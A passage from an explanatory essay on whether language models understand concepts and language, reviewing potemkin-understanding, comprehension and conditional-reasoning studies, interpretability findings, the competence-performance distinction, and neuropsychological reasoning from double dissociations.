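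Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of this objection. They simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that models that passed them did only modestly better afterwards. But their standard for success was ten further correct answers, and a model that slips at random on 5% of questions would fail it about 40% of the time. They also do not measure how often people fail the same tasks, and offer only examples of mistakes that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. If people who can define these concepts misclassify 2% of the examples, models are far worse than people, but most of the gap disappears if people misclassify 20%.

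Some errors may also have little to do with the concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated examples of psychological biases or edited posts to add or remove them, yet it disagreed with the experts on 31% of its classifications. Whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of that disagreement may come from the experts' labels. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 82% of the examples correctly but failed all nine generation tasks. One task was to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A model that understands Pareto optimality could still fail this task by losing track of the numbers.

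### Models that contradict themselves

A model might misuse a concept because it consistently follows a slightly wrong rule, or because it has several conflicting versions of the concept. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model what it had produced and asked whether each item fitted the concept. The *incoherence score* is the share of cases in which the model's answer contradicted what it had been asked to produce, again doubled so that 1 means chance.

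The overall score was 0.22, meaning that models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 (32% of cases) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, but the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04. DeepSeek-R1's results are particularly hard to explain with a general theory of incoherence, because it almost never contradicted itself yet got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong. Its mistakes seem more likely to come from a consistent misreading, or from difficulty with the tasks themselves, than from conflicting concepts.

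A second automatic test needs no human labels and starts from questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades both versions, and any grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

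Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, and both count as a misunderstanding. The test also misses some errors, because a model may make a mistake and then approve it. The overall rate was 0.62, or 31% before doubling. But the test counts every slip as a failure to understand, even when the model fails to spot an error that it had deliberately made subtle. And o3-mini, the most coherent model on the other test, scored 0.66 here, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

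Earlier evidence of the same kind came from a May 2024 study, in which GPT-4 and other models often could not correctly answer questions about text or images that AI had generated. Science News reported in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, called this a paradox by human standards, because for people "understanding is a prerequisite" for producing the right text.

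If these failures come from incoherent concepts, it is misleading to say that a part is missing. GPT-4o could define the ABAB scheme, write verse and judge whether two words rhyme, so no obvious ability was missing. On this view, it lacked a single concept of rhyme that governed all three. Calling a part missing suggests that the model has the concept and needs only an extra step to apply it. But if the model has several incompatible versions of the concept, the extra step would have to use one of them, and nothing would make that version the correct one.

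The rhyme example can also support the opposite diagnosis. The model may have a sound concept of rhyme that it uses to judge a poem but cannot use to write one, which would be the kind of disconnection Zhang's split-brain thesis describes. Mancoridis and colleagues write of incoherence in "concept representations", but they compared only outputs, not internal states. Two contradictory answers could come from two conflicting concepts, or from one concept that the model used for only one of the answers.

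### Who kissed whom?

*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2024) also tests understanding, but with much simpler material. Critics of the group's earlier work on grammar had objected that judging whether a sentence is grammatical is a special skill, which a model may lack even if it uses language well, so the group asked models about meaning. In one item, the model is told that "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy.

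The 40 questions used common verbs and no negation, and each involved either three or five named people. The researchers tested seven models between December 2023 and February 2024: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. Each model answered every question three times at any length and three times after being told to use one word. For comparison, 400 people each answered half the questions three times.

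As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right and Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, while people got about 90%. The models' answers were also inconsistent. Falcon gave the same answer all three times to 83% of the questions and Bard to 66%, whereas people hardly ever changed their answers.

Dentella and colleagues emphasize mistakes that they think no person would make. Given the sentence "John read to himself, Anthony and Franck", Gemini failed to determine whether anyone had read to Franck, and its answer listed further information it would need, such as what John was reading. They conclude that the models lack a real understanding of language and reproduce patterns from their training texts. But they also suggest that the cause is the lack of a "compositional operator" that would combine grammar and meaning, which amounts to a missing component. Their view differs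 from the one in the previous section mainly in how important they consider this component, since they think a system without it would not understand sentences at all.

Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better Than Humans*, reply that the test overestimated people and underestimated models. They gave the same questions to 120 new participants. Those who could reread the text got 85% right, and those who saw the question only after the text disappeared got 73% right. Falcon and GPT-4 did better than the second group. In December 2025 the researchers also tested the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5, and both answered every question correctly.

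They also found problems with the questions. Two fifths of the questions are about actions that people usually return, such as kissing and hugging. For example, if Mary kissed Alice, was Mary kissed? The official answer is no, because the text does not say she was, but people often assume that Alice kissed her back. People, Bard and Gemini all made more errors on these questions.

The scoring was also open to dispute. Rakshit and colleagues asked new participants to judge the models' 840 longer replies, and overturned the original score whenever at least 80% of the judges disagreed with it. This changed 191 replies from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, which raised the models' accuracy on these replies by about 16 percentage points. Much of the reported failure on longer replies therefore depended on the original scoring.

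Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 2 assigned to "Yes" and "No" after each text. The correct answer had the higher probability on every question, although the model's own replies had been right only two thirds of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Llama 2 was only matching surface patterns. It looks more like the model contained the relevant information, but that information did not control its replies.

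The critics of language models do not accept probabilities as evidence. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) argue in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that a probability is a number that people must interpret, so reading probabilities is "not a language task". They have a point about how well a chatbot communicates, since users see replies and not probabilities. But the probabilities are relevant evidence of whether the model can distinguish what the text says from what it does not.

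Researchers who hold this view don't take high scores as proof of understanding. In September 2023 they tested ChatGPT-4 on the grammar of difficult sentences, and it got 80% right while people got 76%. They noted that its advantage came entirely from the grammatical sentences, and that it changed its answer to a repeated question more often than people did (12.5% of the time against 9.6%).

### What people infer from "if"

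Newer models also interpret "if" differently from people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models, tested in October and November 2025, with 313 people in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. Two of the researchers had also worked on the comprehension test.

In elementary logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. So "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" does not rule out my giving you $50 even if you don't mow it. But people normally take it to mean that you'll get the money only if you mow the lawn, reading "if" as "if and only if". They interpret "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" differently, because the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Linguists call sentences like this "biscuit conditionals".

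The crucial items described a situation in which the first half of the sentence was false. In one, Mary has said that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, but the lawn has not been mowed. The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money, and the expected answer is no. In another, John is not hungry, the question is whether there is pizza, and the expected answer is yes.

People gave the expected answer to more than 88% of the lawn questions but only 57% of the pizza questions. Most models fell into two groups. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to the logical meaning of "if" and failed both kinds of question. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, read every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 got 97% of the lawn questions right and 17% of the pizza questions. Neither a model's type of training nor its design predicted whether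 it would do well.

Morosi and colleagues conclude that models handle literal meaning well but do not adjust it to context the way people do. Their results are good evidence that models differ from people, but weaker evidence that models fail to understand. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn questions and 3% of the pizza questions, which suggests that it usually declined to say either yes or no. Declining is strictly correct, since Mary's words leave both matters open. People also missed the expected reading of the pizza sentences 43% of the time, and nobody concludes from this that they do not understand "if".

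These models apply a single rule too rigidly, which is quite unlike the incoherence that Mancoridis and colleagues describe, where models apply a concept inconsistently. Both patterns differ from human behavior, but they would need different explanations. Morosi and colleagues describe this kind of reasoning as an ability that is still emerging, and suggest that models may need richer contact with the world or explicit ways to represent what a speaker wants.

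### Can a system learn meaning from form?

Some people who hold this view think that no amount of progress on such tests would show understanding. Evelina Leivada, the senior researcher on the comprehension test, has said that good performance may hide flaws "inherent to language modeling as a method", according to *Your favorite virtual assistant responds to you*, an article from the Autonomous University of Barcelona (2025). Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument for this position in 2020.

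*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) sets out the steps of the argument. A language model learns only from linguistic form, the observable marks that make up its training text. Nobody can learn meaning from form alone. So a language model cannot grasp meaning, however much text it processes.

Bender and Koller illustrated the second step with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one islander. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected any of the words with bears or sticks.

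The main objection to this argument is to its second step. *The Singleton Fallacy* argues that learning from language is a way of learning about the world, because people use language to record their experiences and knowledge. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a model is trained on a large part of what people have written about bears, sticks and weapons, and that text contains traces of how those things are related. Whether the traces are enough for understanding is partly an empirical question, which the octopus story cannot answer.

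The reply is stronger for some aspects of meaning than for others. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* distinguishes inferential competence, which concerns how words relate to one another, from referential competence, which concerns how they relate to things in the world. Text is full of evidence about how words relate to one another. A reader could learn from text alone that a bear is an animal and that animals can be dangerous, and still be unable to recognize a bear.

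Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reject even the inferential part. They were answering the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who had defended machine understanding and, they say, overlooked the difference between language in use and the inert strings of symbols on a hard drive. In their view, a model only applies a gigantic equation to such strings. That describes the arithmetic correctly, but it does not show that the system lacks understanding, because a complete physical description of a human brain would not mention meaning either.

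Even if the argument from form is correct, the test results in this section do not support it, because it would apply equally to a model that learned from form alone and never made a mistake. For the same reason, better scores cannot refute it. Evidence could weaken the potemkin argument, which would lose its main support if models began to use concepts as reliably as they define them. The argument from form applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. As Dentella, Günther and Leivada point out, ChatGPT-4 was already a multimodal model in 2023, and its developers had trained it further on human feedback.

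## The view that understanding comes in kinds, or that the test is at fault

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model may understand some things and have only memorized others, and that it can use both understanding and rote memory on the same question. Saying that a model does or doesn't understand a concept assumes that it deals with the concept in a single way, which they reject. Other researchers look at the test first, since they think a model can fail a task it is able to do because of how someone asked the question or how little room it had to work out the answer.

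### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding by what each connects. *Conceptual understanding* connects the many appearances of one thing, *state-of-the-world understanding* connects things into facts, and *principled understanding* connects facts under a rule. They associate each kind with a form of internal organization that researchers can look for.

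For concepts, that organization is a *feature*. An internal state can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A feature is a direction in this space, and a state that lies further along it registers the corresponding thing more strongly. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. The feature can therefore drive what the model writes, but ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much the feature contributes to an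 ordinary answer.

The main example of understanding states of the world is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. One move can flip many discs, so the list does not directly show who holds which square. The model still almost always produced legal moves, even in games with an opening that the researchers had kept out of its training. Nanda and colleagues then trained a simple probe for each of the 64 squares. The probes recovered the whole board, as long as the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When the researchers changed the board in the model's internal states, it produced moves that were legal only on the changed board.

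Othello is a favorable case, since the board is small and the rules never change. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a worse result from Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly but broke down when the researchers added unusual detours, and the street map implied by their predictions contained many impossible streets. An Othello model trained on random games passed the same kind of test, but one trained on championship games failed. A model seems to build a coherent picture of its world only if its training data include odd cases as well as sensible ones.

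For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz turn to a tiny transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers "modulo 113". This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them: 55 + 71 makes 126, which goes once around and lands on 13. At first the network got the sums in its training set right and did badly on others, as if it had memorized a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as rotations around a circle. In simplified form, it scored each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* as follows:

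score of *c* = the sum, over five frequencies *k*, of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For the right answer, every cosine equals 1, the highest possible value. One frequency would not be enough to single it out, because with *k* = 1 the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as 13. With *k* = 50, 14 drops to about −0.94, but 22 scores 0.994. The network adds up the cosines for several frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

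Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding *crystallized* because it stays fixed once training ends. They distinguish it from *fluid* understanding, which involves discovering a new principle while working on a problem. A model that fails an unfamiliar puzzle may therefore still understand the principles it learned in training.

A skeptic could point out that a pocket calculator also follows a general rule for addition, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that engineers gave the calculator its rule, whereas the network found one that unified thousands of separate examples. That answer will not persuade anyone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world.

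### When the shortcut answers

Large models rarely rely on one mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs several at once. One estimates that the sum is about 92, others compute its final digits, and combining these results gives 95. Beckmann and Queloz call a model's mechanisms a "motley mix", ranging from memorized text through crude rules of thumb to compact general procedures. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are good enough by then.

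These mechanisms can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that detects whether an argument is logically valid from its form alone. But the model is less likely to accept a valid argument whose premises are absurd, such as one that treats apples as a kind of institution, because mechanisms that respond to the content outweigh the circuit. The circuit still contributes to the answer, so strictly speaking it is neither missing nor disconnected.

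If understanding belongs to individual mechanisms, this model understands validity and has a coordination problem. Beckmann and Queloz are more reluctant to credit models with understanding. They say that people also use shortcuts, but can notice and override them, and try to explain many things with a few principles. A model has a huge number of mechanisms, which vary greatly in quality and mostly work side by side without central control. Finding a sound one among them therefore doesn't justify the trust we would give a person who understands.

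Whether the failure is one of coordination or of understanding seems to depend on the concept. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, however silly they are. Anyone who judges validity by how silly the statements are has missed part of what validity means, so the model's error is partly a failure of understanding. (People make the same error, which psychologists call belief bias, and we usually say that they understand validity imperfectly.) But when a network has learned to add modulo 113 and an old memorized answer makes the result wrong, the network has nothing left to learn about addition, so the failure is better described as one of coordination.

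If researchers credited every success to understanding and blamed every failure on shortcuts, no result could count against this account. They need to identify the better mechanism independently and show that it would have given the right answer to the question the model got wrong.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. A tired speaker can lose track of a long sentence without forgetting any grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. According to *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), he argued that scores may not reflect competence because researchers give the tasks to people and machines in different ways.

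Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the definitions of performance and competence so that they don't assume a humanlike knower. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because of panic. They say researchers readily suspect language models of something like cheating but seldom ask whether something prevented a model from showing what it can do.

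They call this one-sidedness *anthropocentric bias* and describe two forms. *Auxiliary oversight* is the assumption that failing a test always means the model lacks the ability being tested. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is the refusal to credit a model with an ability because its method differs from people's. On their view, Claude's strange way of adding doesn't count against it if the method works on new sums, whereas a table of memorized answers would not be competence. Beckmann and Queloz are more demanding, since they value a few unifying principles over many shortcuts even when both give right answers.

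Millière and Rathkopf identify three kinds of obstacle that can hide an ability:

- *Auxiliary task demands* are things that a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. A model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied", yet answer wrongly when a researcher labels the sentences 1 and 2 and asks which is better English.
- *Computational bottlenecks* limit how much work a model can do before it answers. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat its internal processing as often as the user likes. Given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big, it favored "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more.
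- *Mechanistic interference* occurs when another process disrupts the mechanism that could solve the task, as the memorized sums did in the network that added modulo 113.

The form of a model's input can also cause failures. Models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. If so, the mistake comes more from how the model perceives the word than from how it reasons.

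It is not always obvious which demands are auxiliary. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program they can run. Millière and Rathkopf propose that a demand is auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires looking inside the model. Until someone does that, the claim that counting alone caused the failures is a hypothesis, which researchers can test by doing the counting for the model.

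Fairness also requires judging people and models by the same standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's term for measuring other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. If we excuse people's mistakes as errors of performance rather than gaps in competence, we need a reason to treat a model's mistakes differently.

### Making the task easier, or the same task longer

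Lampinen's experiment, in which two example sentences raised a model above human accuracy on nested grammar, showed how much test conditions can matter. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether extra task demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They used 13 open models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. The first comparison used number patterns and trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model either had to produce an answer or only had to give the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives. The second comparison used two language tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. The researchers either asked the model a question about language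 or read its probabilities directly.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage shrank as models grew. The shrinkage was statistically significant for number patterns (*p* = 0.009), word prediction (*p* = 0.005) and grammar (*p* = 0.046), but not for the trick questions, where larger models strongly favored the tempting wrong answer. Hu and Frank also tracked one model with 7 billion weights through its training, and the less demanding method detected its abilities earlier.

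The number-pattern results are weaker evidence than they look. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a model that has to produce the digits will almost never guess them. Weak models would therefore show a large gap between the two methods even if they had no hidden ability. This problem doesn't affect the grammar test, where guessing gives 50% under both methods, or word prediction, which Hu and Frank measured by the probability of the correct word. Those results support their conclusion better, though the grammar result only narrowly reached significance.

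Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply a stricter test to newer models. They keep the rule the same and make the problem longer. From shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", a model must determine whether the person at one end of a line is in front of the person at the other end. Each problem also has a second version, with some statements turned around ("Bob is behind Amy"). To count as competent, a model must get every version right at every length.

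With four names, GPT-4.1 got both versions right 97.0% of the time. With 1,024 names, this fell to 56.8%, although its average accuracy was 73.1%. On nearly a third of the pairs, it got one version right and the other wrong, so its answer depended on the wording. Across all lengths, its accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when "front" and "behind" became "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78% of the "left" and "right" questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

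Much of this looks like a bottleneck. For lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the original versions and 82.6% of the rewritten ones right without written reasoning. At its highest reasoning setting, it got 99.9% and 99.4%. With 2,048 names, it got 94.0% of the original versions right at that setting but only 65.0% of the rewritten ones, even though it had room to finish its answers. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these longest problems, so length may not be the only cause.

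Jiang and Zhai's standard shows that a test can also be too strict. It allows no errors at any length, which leaves almost no room for the difference between competence and performance. No person could keep 2,047 shuffled statements in mind, but we would not conclude that people fail to understand "in front of". Jiang and Zhai did not test people, and they say that their method can expose failures but cannot locate the cause.

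### What a true lack of competence would look like

Some researchers would abandon that difference for language models. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote the linguist Roni Katzir's claim that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault". This is hard to maintain when the same model succeeds as soon as it has more time to work. But if any failure can be put down to some unknown obstacle, nobody can ever show that a model lacks an ability, and Katzir's position guards against that.

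*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability *latent* if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal states as it runs) can bring it out, and *absent* if the model needs further training to acquire it. The ability must also survive small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability of solving a task within a fixed budget of computation. A task is out of reach if that probability is practically zero, and the model has the capability only if the probability exceeds some reliable minimum. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts, but we would hardly call it competent.

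Help can also remove a step that the test was supposed to measure. If a researcher tells a model that Hungary's capital is Budapest and then asks which river runs through it, the model no longer has to find the capital and use it in the next step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gave 12 models that handle both images and text the prerequisites for various tasks. Their average score on the cognitive tasks rose from 0.406 to 0.721. Trouble with the prerequisites evidently accounted for much of the failure, but the help also left the models less to do, and they still made mistakes on the rest.

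The best available rule is that whoever excuses a model's failure bears the burden of proof. They should name the obstacle in advance, remove it, and show that the model then succeeds on new examples. They should also give the same help to a model known to lack the ability, because if that model succeeds too, the help is supplying the answer. If many reasonable kinds of help fail and only training works, it is sensible to conclude that the model lacked the ability. The potemkin results have not yet been tested this way.

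A complete answer would require examining a model's internal workings as well as its mistakes, as the network that learned modular addition shows. Early in training, it failed on new sums because it had only memorized old ones, so there was no general method for a better prompt to bring out. Later, it had formed the general method but still made mistakes because the memorized answers interfered until training removed them. Researchers could not have distinguished these stages from the wrong answers alone. They did so by switching off the general circuit and, separately, everything else, then measuring what each could do alone.

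## What a pattern of failures can prove about hidden parts

The researchers who studied modular addition could switch off a circuit and see what the network could still do. Neuropsychologists cannot do that to people, so they infer the mind's parts from what patients can and can't do after a brain injury. Researchers who argue that a language model lacks some part often borrow this reasoning, so its limits matter for claims about models too.

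### One patient, then two

In *Double Dissociation*, Davies (2010) traces the reasoning to the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber discussed injuries to the temporal lobes that make it hard to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. He pointed out that these injuries don't prove the damaged area is specifically for vision, because the same area might serve both senses, with sight more vulnerable to damage.

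In an invented example, three people with brain injuries take a grammar test and an arithmetic test. Healthy people score 98% on grammar and 97% on arithmetic.

| Patient | Grammar, % right | Arithmetic, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 96 | 45 |
| Boris | 40 | 94 |
| Clara | 15 | 30 |

Anna's scores alone are a single dissociation. Her injury may have damaged machinery used only for arithmetic, or it may have reduced a general capacity, such as attention, that both tests use but arithmetic needs more of. The healthy scores can't rule out the second explanation, because they are all near the maximum and so don't show which task would suffer first if that capacity were reduced.

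Boris's scores make that explanation much harder to believe. If both tests relied on one capacity, his arithmetic score would mean he had lost less of it than Anna, but his grammar score would mean he had lost more. A double dissociation is therefore stronger evidence than a single one.

Loss of a single capacity can produce what looks like a double dissociation. Anna is better at grammar than arithmetic and Clara is better at arithmetic than grammar, but Anna beats Clara on both tests. They could have this pattern if Clara has lost more of the capacity, and if arithmetic declines steadily with the loss while grammar holds up for a time and then collapses. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) works through a similar case, with one patient at 75% of capacity and another at 30%. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice called such patterns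 *resource artifacts* in 1988. To exclude them, he compared the patients with each other on each test and required one to do better on the first test and the other on the second, as Anna and Boris do.

By this standard, much of the evidence about language models is weak. The scores that Mahowald and colleagues collected show good grammar with unreliable reasoning, but not the reverse. The Hungarian example has the same weakness, because the model answers two short questions and misses the long one, which may simply be harder.

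Two patients show how a double dissociation can weaken a theory. The dominant view in the 1960s was that memories reach long-term storage through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted that view. After surgeons removed tissue from both of his temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but could not retain new events. Patient KF, who had a head injury, showed the opposite pattern, recalling only the first of two digits but performing normally on a test of long-term learning. When Shallice first heard about KF from his colleague Elizabeth Warrington, he told her the case was "theoretically impossible". The two patients shifted support toward theories with a second route into long-term memory.

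Drawing conclusions about healthy minds from patients requires some assumptions. Max Coltheart, a leading defender of this method, assumes that an injury can remove or impair parts of the mind but cannot add new ones. Researchers also assume that all patients had the same parts before their injuries. Two damaged copies of one language model meet this second assumption, but two different models may not. If GPT-4o fails at rhyme and Llama 3.3 fails at game theory, we can't assume that they started with the same parts, as researchers do with patients.

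### Double dissociations without separate modules

David Plaut published the best-known counterexample in 1995, using a network that reads words by way of their meanings. The letters produce a rough meaning, which a loop of further connections refines. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections leading from the letters, the network had severe trouble with abstract words and much less with concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections leading into the loop, it did worse on concrete words than on abstract ones. Yet the network has no module for either kind of word, because every connection works on both.

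The pattern comes from how the network represents meanings. Concrete words have more features of meaning than abstract words, and these features tend to occur together. Training therefore gives concrete words stronger *attractors*, which are stable patterns toward which the loop pulls a rough first guess. The network can recover a concrete word from a poor first guess, but it relies on the loop more for concrete words than for abstract ones.

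Plaut's result shows that one kind of damage can impair one task more than another, and a second kind can do the reverse, even when neither task has a part of its own. The network still has parts, since the first pathway and the loop do different jobs. A researcher who saw only the failures could correctly infer two kinds of damage, but would probably misidentify what had been damaged. The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because "grammar" and "reasoning" are our names for groups of tasks, and nothing inside a model has to correspond to them.

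Plunkett and Bandelow went further in 2006 with a network that has only one route. They trained it to produce plurals and past tenses, then made 13,720 damaged copies, each missing a random 1% of its connections. They counted an ability as spared if it kept at least 95% of its original accuracy and as impaired if it kept no more than half. The damage spared regular verbs and impaired irregular verbs in 126 copies, and did the opposite in one. From these figures, Davies estimates that two randomly chosen copies would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. Someone who searches thousands of cases for such a pair may well still find one.

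Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, object to the inference. They argue that a single process can produce a double dissociation. They also say the inference depends on an assumption most psychologists would reject, that each injury or experimental condition affects only one process. Suppose one language model tends to answer "yes" and another tends to answer "no". The first will do better on questions whose correct answer is yes, and the second on questions whose correct answer is no. Their scores cross over as Anna's and Boris's do, but the models differ only in how readily they say yes.

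Dunn and Kirsner propose looking instead for a *reversed association*, which requires at least three cases. Scores on the two tests must move in the same direction between some cases and in opposite directions between others. The invented patients qualify because Anna beats Clara on both tests but beats Boris only on grammar. No single process could produce all three patients' scores if, on each test, having more of that process always raises the score or always lowers it.

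On that assumption, a reversed association requires at least two processes. Dunn and Kirsner also thought that the processes had to be independent of each other, but Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence* (2003), show that this is wrong. In their counterexample, the first process has strength *p*, the second always has strength −*p*², and the score on one test is the sum of the two:

score = *p* − *p*²

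The score rises until *p* reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on the other test rises steadily with *p*, the two tests show a reversed association, even though the first process completely determines the second.

Even where two independent parts exist, they may be very small. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. Together they form a double dissociation, but people don't have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Chater also describes someone with an injured right hand, who can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard with it. Someone with injured legs can write on the board from a chair but can't pick fruit from one. Both tasks normally use the hand and the legs, but each injury prevents only one of them because the tasks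 have different backups.

A system can also have modules that its failures don't reveal. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged piece by piece. They concluded that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's modules, even when it has them.

### What the defenders claim

Defenders of the method accept many of these points but say they never relied on proof. Shallice himself complained in 1988 that his colleagues treated the step from a dissociation to separate subsystems almost as a logical inference. His counterexample was two people with blind spots in different parts of their visual field. They form a double dissociation, but nobody would say that each patch of the visual field has its own module.

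Coltheart and Davies defend the inference as a search for the best explanation. Davies puts the idea in terms of probability:

odds of two routes after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there are two routes ÷ chance of the evidence if there is one)

In the one-route network that Plunkett and Bandelow damaged, the chance of a double dissociation was 1.3 in a million. Davies says that to find the chance with two routes, someone would have to damage a two-route network in the same way and count the double dissociations. If they were more common in that network, finding a double dissociation would be evidence for two routes but wouldn't prove there are two.

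Knowing the location of the damage also helps. In an illustration with invented probabilities, Davies shows that a double dissociation multiplies the odds of two routes by 25.5, or by 50.5 if the two injuries are also known to be in different places. Researchers who damage an open model have this advantage because they know exactly which weights they changed.

The dispute over reading aloud is an example of this reasoning. Some patients can read invented words such as "slint" but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint". Others read "pint" correctly but struggle with "slint". Coltheart explains the difference with two routes, one that looks up known words and one that converts letters into sounds by rule. Seidenberg and McClelland replied in 1989 with a single network that handled both regular and irregular words, though it read invented words less well than people do. Coltheart's group then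 built a program with two routes that reproduced both disorders. Their rivals' later theory also has two routes but assigns them different tasks. The patients' errors could not settle which theory was right, but they gave both sides a precise pattern to explain. People who claim that language models lack a part seldom predict failures in such detail.

### Intact but cut off

The damage discussed so far has mostly been to the parts themselves, but a task can also fail because a connection between two working parts is broken. Carl Wernicke had this idea in 1874. According to *Disconnection Syndromes* (Gürvit and Marangozoğlu Samancı, 2022), he reasoned that the brain's area for the sounds of words must be connected to its area for producing speech. He predicted that an injury cutting this connection would cause a disorder he had never seen. Neurologists now call it conduction aphasia. People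 who have it understand speech and talk fluently but struggle to repeat what they hear.

Other neurologists soon explained more disorders this way. Kussmaul described people who could not understand spoken language but had no trouble with written language, and attributed this to a break between hearing and the language areas. Jules Déjérine reported a patient who could write but not read. In 1965 the American neurologist Norman Geschwind revived the approach in a 116-page article on disconnection in animals and people.

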